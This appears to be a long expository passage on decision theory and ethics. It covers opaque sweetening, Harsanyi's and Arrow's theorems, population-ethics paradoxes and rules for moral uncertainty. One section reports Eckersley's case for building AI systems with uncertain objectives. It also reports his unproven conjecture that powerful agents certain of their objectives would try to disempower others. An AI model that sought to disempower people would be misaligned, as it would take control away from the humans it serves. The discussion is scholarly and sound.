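The philosopher Caspar Hare found a problem that arises when incommensurable prizes depend on chance. A fair coin decides which career you get, and you can choose between two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| With the bonus | Law plus $1,000 | Music plus $1,000 |
| Without the bonus | Music | Law |

Both gambles give you an even chance of each career, and one adds $1,000 whatever happens, so it seems you should take the one with the bonus. But law plus $1,000 is not better than music if the coin lands heads, and music plus $1,000 is not better than law if it lands tails. So you know in advance that the bonus gamble won't turn out better than the other. Philosophers call this problem "opaque sweetening" because the extra $1,000 is certain but you can't see which career it will come with.

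Hare thinks you should take the bonus. Any set of utility functions that value the money gives the same answer, because each function gives the bonus gamble a higher average. Another reason to take the bonus is that swapping heads and tails in the second gamble wouldn't change your chances of anything. After the swap, the bonus gamble would give you the same career as the other gamble plus $1,000, whichever way the coin landed, so it would plainly be better. Anyone who thinks you may refuse the bonus in the original case must say it matters which side of the coin goes with which career. Several philosophers accept this, and the dispute continues.

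Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, uses Negative Dominance, a weaker principle that is harder to reject. Under this principle, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Hare's bonus gamble meets this condition because law plus $1,000 is better than law.

Lederman's example is about apples and oranges, but we can use the station that recognises no trade-offs. Let (4, −2) mean four more lives saved and two fewer promises kept than if the staff do nothing, which is (0, 0). Neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) is better than (0, 0). By Negative Dominance, an even chance of one or the other isn't better either. But its expected value is (1, 1), which is better than (0, 0) on both factors. The other axioms lead to the same conclusion:

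1. With promises held fixed, suppose the staff care only about the expected number of lives. Then an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as (0, 0). If they treat promises the same way, so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, a lottery that gives each of these four outcomes a one in four chance is also as good as (0, 0).
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each change improves one factor and leaves the other alone, so the new lottery is better than (0, 0).
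4. Two of its outcomes are now (4, 0) and (4, −4), and an even chance of those is as good as (4, −2). The other two are (0, 4) and (−4, 4), and an even chance of those is as good as (−2, 4).
5. By independence again, an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) is better than (0, 0).

Lederman shows that a conflict remains if the staff dislike risk or accept some trade-offs between the factors. Someone with an incomplete ranking of this kind must therefore give up either independence or Negative Dominance. Every set of utility functions satisfies independence, so giving up independence means giving up the method. Lederman proves that, without independence, Negative Dominance is consistent with several other plausible principles, but hasn't found a simple formula for the resulting ranking.

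Giving up Negative Dominance seems less objectionable to those who think in terms of sets of utility functions. Suppose one function counts a life as worth three promises, and another counts a promise as worth three lives. The first ranks (4, −2) above (0, 0), and the second ranks (−2, 4) above it. Each function satisfies Negative Dominance, but because of a different outcome, so neither outcome is better than (0, 0) on both functions. The case for accepting the gamble is also stronger if the staff face it often. After a hundred independent gambles like this, they would have a more than 99% chance of being ahead on both lives and promises. That doesn't show that a single gamble is worth taking, but staff who refuse each one because it isn't better will almost certainly do worse on both factors than if they had accepted them all.

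Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use the problem to argue against incommensurability. Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are incommensurable, and two people's lives depend on a fair coin. In the first lottery, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides who becomes which. In the second, both become slightly happier artists on heads and both become bankers on tails. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, since each still has an even chance of becoming an artist or a banker but would be slightly happier as an artist, so it seems better overall. But each of its outcomes seems incommensurable with each outcome of the first lottery, so by Negative Dominance it isn't better.

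If all lives are comparable, the conflict disappears. Tarsney and colleagues think anyone who still believes in incommensurability should probably reject Negative Dominance, especially if they think incommensurability is vagueness. Rejecting it would also mean giving up a popular argument for refusing Hare's bonus, which is that you needn't prefer a gamble now if you know you won't prefer its result later.

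### Losing out through a series of choices

Incomplete rankings can also leave people with something worse than they could have had. Broome adapts an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student in wartime France can stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French forces in Britain. On Monday he can leave by a fairly safe route, but he stays. By Tuesday that route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. If staying is incommensurable with both routes, neither choice was worse than its alternative, yet he has taken the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one.

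If someone then offered to restore the safe route for a small fee, it would seem reasonable to pay. The student would have paid for something he could have had for free, and in principle the cycle could repeat. Philosophers call this a money pump. It can't happen to someone with a complete and transitive ranking who never picks a worse option. If staying is at least as good as the safe route, and the safe route is better than the dangerous one, then staying is better than the dangerous route. Some conclude that a rational agent needs a complete ranking.

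The argument shows only that the student may lose out, since he could also have stayed on Tuesday. He can protect himself by remembering what he has turned down. In an essay from 2000, Broome suggested that choosing to stay over a good way of leaving is also a decision against any worse way of leaving. By Tuesday, then, the student has already rejected the dangerous route. He may change his mind, but only if he disowns Monday's choice. This suggests that a person should never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down.

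Others look for something in the first choice that makes the second one wrong. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that a career is worth having only if one sticks to it, so someone who keeps switching misses what made each career worth choosing. This explains career choices better than choices between, say, an apple and an orange. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so create a new reason for it. If the student commits himself to his mother on Monday, then on Tuesday staying may be better than leaving. But Chang accepts that a person may drift into a decision without committing herself to anything, and Broome points out that the student may then have done nothing wrong.

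Broome now thinks vagueness gives the best explanation. However we make "better" precise, either the safe route was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous route. So the student definitely made a mistake on one of the two days, even if it isn't definite which. Broome argues that if the options were truly incommensurable, we would have to say that the student may have done nothing wrong.

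This argument may not favour vagueness as much as Broome thinks. Any function that ranks the safe route above the dangerous one also ranks at least one of the student's two choices below its alternative. People who believe in parity could therefore require that at least one function in the set fit all of a person's choices. Rabinowicz similarly proposes that permissible preferences must not be circular. Broome replies that the student might change his preference overnight, and it isn't clear that this would be wrong.

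In the same chapter, Broome gives a case against the simple rule about remembering past choices. Suppose both routes are definitely better than staying. The student wrongly stays on Monday, and on Tuesday only the dangerous route is left. The rule forbids him to take it, because it is worse than the route he turned down. But he clearly should take it, since it is the best he can do. A defender could limit the rule to choices where neither option is better than the other. Even then, what the student may do on Tuesday would depend on what he turned down on Monday, so two students with the same mother, dangers and options could have different permissible choices.

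## Ranking outcomes for many people: theorems for and against one function

A health service or a government has to rank outcomes for many people, who may disagree about which outcome is best. One theorem about combining their preferences into a single overall ranking supports a particular kind of utility function. Others show that no ranking can meet every condition that people would like it to meet.

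### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi published the strongest result in favour of a single function in 1955. He considered a fixed group of people. Each person has a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for her, and a further ranking orders the lotteries by how good they are overall. (Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but "better" can replace "preferred" here too.) The theorem, as stated by Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, makes three assumptions:

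- Each person's ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The overall ranking satisfies them too.
- The overall ranking respects unanimity. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

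*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. Suppose two people, Ann and Bob, each have a utility from 0 to 1. Let (a, b) be an outcome that gives Ann utility a and Bob utility b, and let V(a, b) be its overall utility, with V(0, 0) = 0.

1. Compare two gambles. One gives an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0), and the other an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b). Either way, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. The gambles are equally good for each of them, so they are equally good overall.
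2. The overall ranking goes by expected utility, so V(a, b) + V(0, 0) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). Since V(0, 0) is 0, V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).
3. For Ann, a utility of a is exactly as good as a probability a of getting 1, with 0 otherwise. If Bob gets 0 in any case, these are equally good overall, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). In the same way, V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1).
4. Write w for V(1, 0) and v for V(0, 1). Then V(a, b) = wa + vb.

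The first step is additive independence again, applied to people instead of factors. Harsanyi didn't need to assume it, because it follows from respect for unanimity. The proof does assume that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi's own proof also relied on this, though he didn't say so until 1992.

People who care about equality can object to the first step. If a and b stand for equally good lives, the first gamble always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, and the second never does. An egalitarian may prefer the first gamble even though it is no better for Ann or for Bob. Greaves accepts that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the unanimity condition for gambles.

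Unanimity is also less convincing when it rests on conflicting beliefs, as it did among Broome's farmers. Harsanyi's theorem avoids such cases by giving everyone lotteries with the same known probabilities. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) report in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* that if people instead use their own probabilities, the positive result becomes an impossibility unless they all have the same beliefs.

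### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. Suppose Ann's scale runs from death to survival, and Bob's runs from a dull lunch to a good one. Equal weights would make Bob's lunch matter as much as Ann's life. To choose better weights, we have to compare what is at stake for each of them, and we can't get that comparison from their rankings of lotteries. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

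We could settle the weights by adding a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that everyone's utility must then be the same function of wellbeing, apart from constants that cancel out. But the principle makes sense only if we can already say when Ann and Bob are equally well off. Harsanyi thought a rational and impartial person must at least act as if she could compare people's wellbeing, just as someone weighing hypotheses must act as if she assigned them probabilities.

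Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed about such comparisons. Utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities need not measure it. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her wellbeing. If Ann and Bob both have 5 units of wellbeing, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If Ann has 10 and Bob has none, the total is about 3.2. A utilitarian thinks the two outcomes are equally good, because wellbeing totals 10 in both. The sum of utilities satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions, but it ranks the equal outcome higher, as would prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

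On the same function, 5 units for certain are better for Ann than an even chance of 10 or none. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem is important because it connects these two judgements. Anyone who accepts its assumptions, including impartiality, must be as cautious about risks to one person's wellbeing as she is averse to inequality between people. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs Bernoulli's hypothesis, the view of risk that Broome found unattractive. It says that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected wellbeing is higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for it. The theorem and impartiality already require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. Someone who would refuse to stake a good life on a coin toss may not think symmetry is a strong enough reason to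 accept neutrality.

Harsanyi never quite answered the objection. He accused Sen of a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", because Sen would let society add up the same utilities but refuse to call them welfare. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, "wellbeing" had no definite quantitative meaning. She compares the word to "size": saying that one box is twice the size of another could refer to the length of its sides, the area of its faces or its volume. On this view, Harsanyi could choose a precise meaning, and the one he chose makes the utilitarian formula true.

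Other ways to give wellbeing a scale each have their own assumptions. For example, we could ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but that assumes each further year adds as much as the last. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, though he doesn't think it settles the matter in Harsanyi's favour.

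The function's rankings depend on the missing weights, not on what we call the numbers. The weights also matter when people can't rank every option themselves. Danan and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by representing each person with a set of utility functions. Under a technical condition, if the overall ranking respects unanimity, every function in society's set is a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set. Society's ranking can be less complete than its members' rankings. If Ann and Bob can each rank everything but nobody can settle the weights, society might allow Ann any weight from one-third to two-thirds and leave two options unranked when their order depends on the weight chosen. Society's ranking can also be more complete than its members' rankings if society picks one function from each person's set, but the theorem doesn't determine which one to pick.

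### Arrow's theorem

Harsanyi started from one particular set of individual rankings. Kenneth Arrow had asked a few years earlier for a general rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into a ranking for society. He wanted it to meet four conditions:

- The rule produces a complete and transitive ranking, whatever rankings the individuals have.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does society.
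- Society's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each individual ranks X against Y.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences society always adopts.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options. Majority voting, for example, fails the first. Suppose Ann ranks X above Y and Y above Z, Bob ranks Y above Z and Z above X, and Cal ranks Z above X and X above Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority's ranking is circular.

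Now suppose we know how well off each person would be, on a scale that lets us compare them:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Bob | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Cal | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ranking the options by total welfare removes the circle. This rule works for any set of welfare numbers, respects unanimity and makes nobody a dictator. It still compares X and Y without considering Z, but it uses how well off people are under each option as well as their rankings of the two, and Arrow's third condition allowed only the rankings.

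A more precise measure of each person's welfare doesn't help if we can't compare one person's measure with another's. Multiplying Bob's numbers by 10 would be a harmless change to his own scale, but it would move Y to the top. Arrhenius (1999) points out in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* that Arrow's result holds for such scales too, and that the standard remedy is to allow comparisons between people.

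Comparisons remove the impossibility but don't determine which rule to use. Ranking by total welfare puts X first, then Y, then Z, while ranking by the welfare of the worst-off person reverses that order. Both rules meet the amended conditions.

### Adding people

Some policies affect how many people will ever live, and neither theorem covers these. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how hard it is to rank populations of different sizes. In this version of his mere addition paradox, a life at level 0 is neutral and any life above 0 is worth living:

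| Population | Members | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | the same people at 100, and 199 million more at 1 | 299 million |
| Z | 200 million people at 2 | 400 million |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, more welfare and perfect equality. If the ranking is complete and transitive, Z is therefore better than A. But lives in Z are barely worth living, and might consist of eating potatoes and listening to Muzak. Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that for any population with very high welfare, there is a better, much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living.

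Philosophers and economists have designed functions to avoid this result. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, shows that several of them have other consequences that are just as hard to accept:

| How the function values a population | A verdict it gives |
|---|---|
| Average welfare | With 100 people at 100, adding one person at −100 is better than adding 100 people at 50 |
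| Critical level: subtract 10 from each person's welfare, then add | Adding one person at −10 is better than adding ten people at 5 |
| Ng's theory: multiply the average by a number that grows ever more slowly with population size | With one person at 100, adding one person at −1 (score 94) is better than adding two at 1 (score 92) |
| Sider's theory, with each person counting half as much as the next better-off person | Welfare of 13 and 5 (score 15.5) is better than 10 and 10 (score 15) |

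Average utilitarianism, critical-level utilitarianism and Ng's theory all imply what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare. Sider's theory avoids this conclusion but favours an unequal population with less welfare over an equal one with more, and Sider rejected the theory for that reason.

Later work suggests that better formulas of the same type won't help much. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2021) proves that, within a broad class of compromises between total and average welfare, any that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Spears and Stefánsson find in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021) that, under realistic assumptions about how many people ever live and how well off they are, such compromises have implications that should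 seem repugnant to anyone who rejects total utilitarianism because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

Sakamoto (2022) describes a class of rankings that avoid both conclusions and still satisfy several standard axioms, including impartiality between people and a preference for more equal distributions. But slightly stronger versions of the two requirements bring the impossibility back.

### Arrhenius's cycle

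Arrhenius has proved several theorems of this kind without assuming any particular formula. Eckersley (2019) restates one of the simplest in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. It has four conditions, all of which compare populations that differ only in size and welfare.

- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
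- Dominance Addition: making everyone who already exists better off while adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality Aversion: take any group of well-off people, any low level of welfare, and any level in between. If enough people are at the low level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the level in between.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

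Let A be the population that the Quality condition refers to, with a million people at level 100. Suppose that levels 1, 2 and 3 all count as very low and that 199 million people are enough for Inequality Aversion.

1. Raise the people in A to 101 and add 199 million people at 1. By Dominance Addition, the result, A\*, is at least as good as A.
2. By Inequality Aversion, Z, with 200 million people at 2, is at least as good as A\*.
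3. By Egalitarian Dominance, a population D of 200 million people at 3 is better than Z.
4. By Quality, A is at least as good as D.

By transitivity, A is better than itself, which is impossible. If 199 million people weren't enough for the second step, we could repeat the argument with a larger number.

The theorem excludes only utility functions that satisfy all four conditions, so it doesn't prove that populations have no utility function. Total utilitarianism supplies one that satisfies every condition except Quality.

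Anyone who thinks that adding people at level 1 can make a population worse has reason to doubt Dominance Addition, since a small gain to the others may not make up for that. Arrhenius's 1999 theorem replaces it with two conditions. The first is that adding people with positive welfare is always at least as good as adding people with negative welfare. The second is that there is some number of people whose fall from very high to very low positive welfare can't be justified by raising one person from slightly below zero to slightly above it. The theorem also doesn't require a numerical measure of welfare or a complete ranking.

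### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

The subtitle of Eckersley's paper, "or why your AGI should not have a utility function", refers to artificial general intelligence, but he also had nearer-term systems in mind, such as autonomous weapons, software that predicts reoffending for criminal courts, and systems that allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests. The medical systems affect how long and how well people live, and how many children they have. Eckersley argues that letting a machine learn its objective from people doesn't avoid the problem. If it learns a complete ranking, that ranking must violate at least one of the conditions, and the people who teach it will make the same cyclical judgements.

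Eckersley proposes two alternatives, one of which is an incomplete ranking. If a condition requires A\* to be at least as good as A, it fails only weakly when the two are unranked, but outright when A\* is worse. He proves that if no comparison in a cycle fails outright, at least two must fail weakly. Suppose only one did, for example the comparison between A and D. The other three would still make D better than Z, Z at least as good as A\*, and A\* at least as good as A. By transitivity, D would be better than A, so the two would be ranked after all.

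The other option is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Eckersley proves that in a cycle of n conditions, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. Every complete and transitive ranking violates at least one condition, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and can't all be below 1/n. With Arrhenius's four conditions, at least one has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. If we are certain of Egalitarian Dominance, at least one of the other three has a chance of a third or more.

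Eckersley concludes that nobody should build a high-stakes system around a strict objective function, and that there should always be some cases where such a system is uncertain about the best action. People disagree about which condition to give up, so he thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a machine. When a system can't rank its options, it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better action. If it can estimate each action's probability of being best, it could take the most probable one when the margin is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision.

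He also conjectures that powerful agents who are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that powerful agents who are uncertain of their objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He supports both conjectures by citing the role of moral certainty in totalitarian politics, but proves neither.

The theorems allow a person to be certain. A committed total utilitarian can satisfy the bound by assigning a probability of 1 to violating Quality and 0 to violating the rest. Eckersley's case for uncertainty depends on the further claim that nobody is entitled to such confidence.

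Assigning probabilities to rankings doesn't guarantee consistent choices either. Suppose four rankings each have a 25% probability of being correct, and each violates a different condition. Each condition then has a 75% chance of being satisfied. An agent who compared two populations at a time and always chose the one more likely to be better would move from A to A\*, then to Z, then to D and back to A, just as the majority cycled through X, Y and Z. Eckersley's rule about asking for supervision would reliably prevent this cycle only if it required a lead of more than 50 percentage points.

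### Giving up a condition

Some philosophers think the theorems are not a problem because one of the conditions is false. Simon Knutsson denies that gains for people already well off can make up for someone else's suffering. He says that, partly for this reason, none of Arrhenius's theorems is a problem for views like his. But the four-condition theorem involves no lives with negative welfare, so someone who rejects only trade-offs with suffering must still reject one of its conditions for a different reason. Knutsson also suspects that people who publish on population ethics are disproportionately those who find it unsolved.

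The more common candidate is Quality, and rejecting it means accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*, agreeing that a theory can be adequate even if it implies this conclusion. The conclusion follows from many plausible principles, but they denied that this is a reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. Some signed because they thought the conclusion was true, and others were unsure but didn't think it would matter much. Their agreement removes an objection to total utilitarianism but doesn't show that it is the correct function, since other theories also imply the conclusion.

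Total utilitarianism also implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which Arrhenius (2011) describes in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. It adds people with terrible lives to the larger population in Parfit's original comparison. On the total view, a population with a million people at −100 and 201 million at 1 is better than our million people at 100, because its total welfare is 101 million rather than 100 million.

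### Leaving populations unranked

Parfit came to think that many populations are only imprecisely comparable, in response to another argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. If a much larger population at level 99 would be better than one at level 100, a still larger one at 98 better again, and so on down to level 1, then by transitivity the last population is better than the first. Parfit replied that each population is only "imprecisely equally good" as the one before. This relation isn't transitive, so the first population can still be better than the last.

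He first attributed the imprecision to the difference in numbers but, after criticism from Arrhenius, attributed it to a conflict between values. The best things in life, such as deep friendships, art and science, might make a population better in a way that its welfare levels don't capture. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, finds the second explanation more plausible, but isn't sure it blocks the argument. The last population might contain just as many of the best things as the first, but also much more suffering.

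In 2000 he had raised a more general doubt. If populations are incommensurable because welfare conflicts with other values, we can remove the conflict by restricting the theorems to populations that are equal in those other values. A defender of incommensurability then has to explain why welfare alone would make populations incommensurable.

Broome's theory of population offers one explanation, and Eckersley thinks it satisfies his bounds. Broome holds that it is vague how good a life must be before adding it makes the world better. We can represent this with a set of critical-level functions, one for each level from, say, 0 to 10. At every level, D is better than Z and Z is better than A\*. But D, Z and A\* are each better than A if the level is 0 and worse if it is 10, so A is unranked against all three. Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance hold fully, while Quality and Dominance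 Addition fail only in the weak sense, which is the least failure that Eckersley's theorem allows.

The drawback is that adding people can cancel out a definite harm. Cutting the welfare of the million people in A from 100 to 50 makes things worse at every level in the range. But if the same policy also adds 199 million people at 5, the result is better than A when the level is 0 and worse when it is 10. The policy therefore no longer ranks as worse than A, even though the existing people lose half their welfare.

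## Moral uncertainty and the comparison of rival theories

Someone who assigns probabilities to several moral rankings, as Eckersley recommends, still needs a way to choose between options. Always choosing the option that is more likely to be better can lead her to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also ignores how much better the option would be according to each ranking.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe a rule that takes both into account. Their example is Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Suppose she has a credence in each of several moral theories, and each theory gives every option a choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The expected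 choiceworthiness of an option A is then

p₁c₁(A) + p₂c₂(A) + …

where p₁ is her credence in the first theory, c₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest total whenever the theories supply the numbers that the formula needs.

The main argument for the rule is an analogy with ordinary uncertainty. People wear seat belts even though they probably won't crash, because a crash would be so bad. Makins gives a moral parallel in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*. Someone who thinks eating meat is probably acceptable but might be seriously wrong has a reason to give up a slightly tastier meal.

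If the rule is right, a person who is unsure about morality can still have a single utility function. But the function depends on her credences, so a new argument can change it. It also isn't her best guess at the true moral function. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, gives the example of Raphael, who has one pill and can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin. Helping Martha is better if a theory that favours human beings is true, but Raphael isn't sure that it is, so it may make more sense for him to help Baldwin. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, think such doubts are irrelevant and that people ought to do whatever the true theory requires.

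### How much is a unit worth?

Suppose the rescue coordinator has a credence of 0.7 in theory 1, which counts only lives, and 0.3 in theory 2, which counts only promises:

| | Theory 1 (0.7) | Theory 2 (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Keep the promise | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |

She should keep the promise. But if we halve theory 2's numbers, keeping the promise is worth 5 on that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of keeping it falls to 2.2, and she should save the five instead. Yet within theory 2, halving the numbers is only a harmless change of scale. The answer changes when the promise's value on theory 2 passes about 9.3, and neither theory determines whether the value should be above or below that figure. The problem is the size of theory 2's unit, since adding a constant to its numbers would change both totals equally and leave the answer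 the same.

Makins identifies two difficulties in comparing moral theories. Theories may measure different things, such as wellbeing and respect for rights. Even theories that measure the same thing may lack a common unit, as when two theories both give extra weight to the worse off but disagree about how much.

Riedener quotes the philosopher Edward Gracely, who called comparisons between theories "essentially meaningless". Broome's well-known example compares total and average utilitarianism. In a world of eight billion people, one extra unit of wellbeing for one person raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. If a unit of average wellbeing matters only as much as a unit of total wellbeing, average utilitarianism will hardly ever affect a decision, but any other exchange rate looks arbitrary.

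In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) reaches the same sceptical conclusion by giving a counterexample to a family of rules that includes maximizing expected moral value. He thinks these rules fail because they falsely assume that comparisons between theories are meaningful. MacAskill and colleagues reply that his argument relies on a dominance principle that isn't plausible to anyone unsure how averse to risk morality requires her to be. Even if this answers the counterexample, it doesn't establish how much value on one theory equals a given amount on another.

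We can compare some theories by using what they have in common. If two theories agree about the value of pleasure, and one of them also values beauty, we can choose units that give pleasure the same value in both. Tarsney has defended a method like this. The method doesn't help the coordinator, because her theories have no factor in common.

Jennifer Rose Carr has suggested that a person divide her credence among hypotheses about how choiceworthy each option is, rather than among moral theories, with all the hypotheses using the same unit. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the person still has to justify putting the hypotheses on one scale, and that whether she can do so depends on where her doubts come from. In one of his examples, Extani wonders whether he may eat fish because he can't decide between W. D. Ross's theory and Peter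 Singer's, and he has no way to convert one theory's units into the other's.

Another character, Inti, has conflicting intuitions about animal suffering. Assuming that it hardly matters, she gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1, because avoiding it would frustrate her. Assuming that it matters as much as human suffering, she gives eating the fish −6. Avoiding it is still worth −1, because she thinks her frustration is equally bad in both cases. With equal credences, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should leave the fish. Her comparison is justified because she constructed both hypotheses with the same unit. But the unit comes from her own judgements, and other people's judgements may differ.

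### Riedener's theorem

We could instead start with judgements about which options are better overall given a person's uncertainty, and work out the exchange rate from them. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, proves a theorem that makes this possible. It resembles Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people.

The theorem concerns prospects whose outcomes can depend on which theory is true. For example, a demon might build a button that makes an animal suffer only if a particular theory is true. Riedener makes four assumptions:

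- Each theory's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and ranks at least one prospect above another.
- The overall ranking, which takes the uncertainty about theories into account, satisfies the axioms too.
- The overall ranking respects unanimity, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but among the theories with a positive probability.
- If the overall ranking changes when the theories' probabilities change, the new probabilities fully explain the difference.

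The overall ranking is therefore by expected value, with all the theories' numbers on one scale. Any change of scale must now apply to all the theories at once, so we can no longer halve theory 2's numbers alone.

For example, suppose the coordinator judges that the two rescues would be equally good overall if her credence in theory 2 were 0.25. On theory 1, saving the five is better by 4. If keeping the promise is better by g on theory 2, then 0.75 × 4 = 0.25 × g, so g is 12. With her actual credence of 0.3, theory 2 contributes 3.6 in favour of the promise and theory 1 contributes 2.8 against it, so she should keep the promise. The same exchange rate applies to every other choice that involves these two theories. Riedener proposes that this is all it means for one theory's difference to be three times as large as another's.

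William MacAskill has objected that judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty should be the result of a theory of moral uncertainty, not its starting point. Starting from these judgements may seem circular, but it is not strictly so, because a judgement about an easy case can settle a hard one, and the axioms can show that a person's judgements conflict.

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) raises the more damaging objection that many different sets of judgements satisfy the assumptions. Suppose another coordinator thinks the rescues would be equally good at a credence of 0.4 in theory 2. For her, g is 6, and at a credence of 0.3 she should save the five. She breaks none of Riedener's conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first coordinator's exchange rate to hers. Harsanyi's theorem similarly left people's weights open.

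### Equal say and a universal scale

A different approach is to choose units that give every theory equal influence before we multiply by the credences. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed making the difference in value between the best and worst available options the same on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean.

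When there are only two options, both methods give each theory the same difference between them, so the more credible theory always wins. The coordinator saves the five. Now suppose she could also send the boat somewhere else entirely, in a way that would drown fifteen people. This is worth −15 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. If we set the best option on each theory to 1 and the worst to 0, the scores are:

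| | Theory 1 (0.7) | Theory 2 (0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Keep the promise | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Drown fifteen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She now has to keep the promise because of a terrible option that nobody would consider. That option widens theory 1's range, which makes the difference between the two rescues small by comparison. Equalizing the variance has the same effect here.

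We could prevent this by using all possible options instead of only the available ones. But total utilitarianism puts no limit on how good or bad an option can be, so it has no range, and its variance is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues therefore give each possible option a probability taken from a person's fundamental prior credences, roughly the ones she would have before any evidence. Gustafsson doubts that such credences should affect what a conscientious person does now.

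A universal scale would remove the need for these methods. MacAskill has compared choiceworthiness to electric charge. An object has a definite amount of charge whichever unit we use to measure it. Likewise, there might be absolute amounts of choiceworthiness, so that two theories could use the same scale. Halving theory 2's numbers would then produce a different theory, on which everything matters half as much.

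Gustafsson grants the universal scale for the sake of argument and asks how the coordinator should divide her credence between the two versions. If she splits her 0.3 equally, keeping the promise scores 2.95 and saving the five scores 3.5. If she gives nine-tenths of it to the version with the larger numbers, keeping the promise scores 3.55, which is more than saving the five. The usual arguments for moral theories don't support one version over another, so an arbitrary choice of credences replaces the arbitrary choice of a unit. Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, for example, works equally well however much everything matters.

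### Theories without numbers

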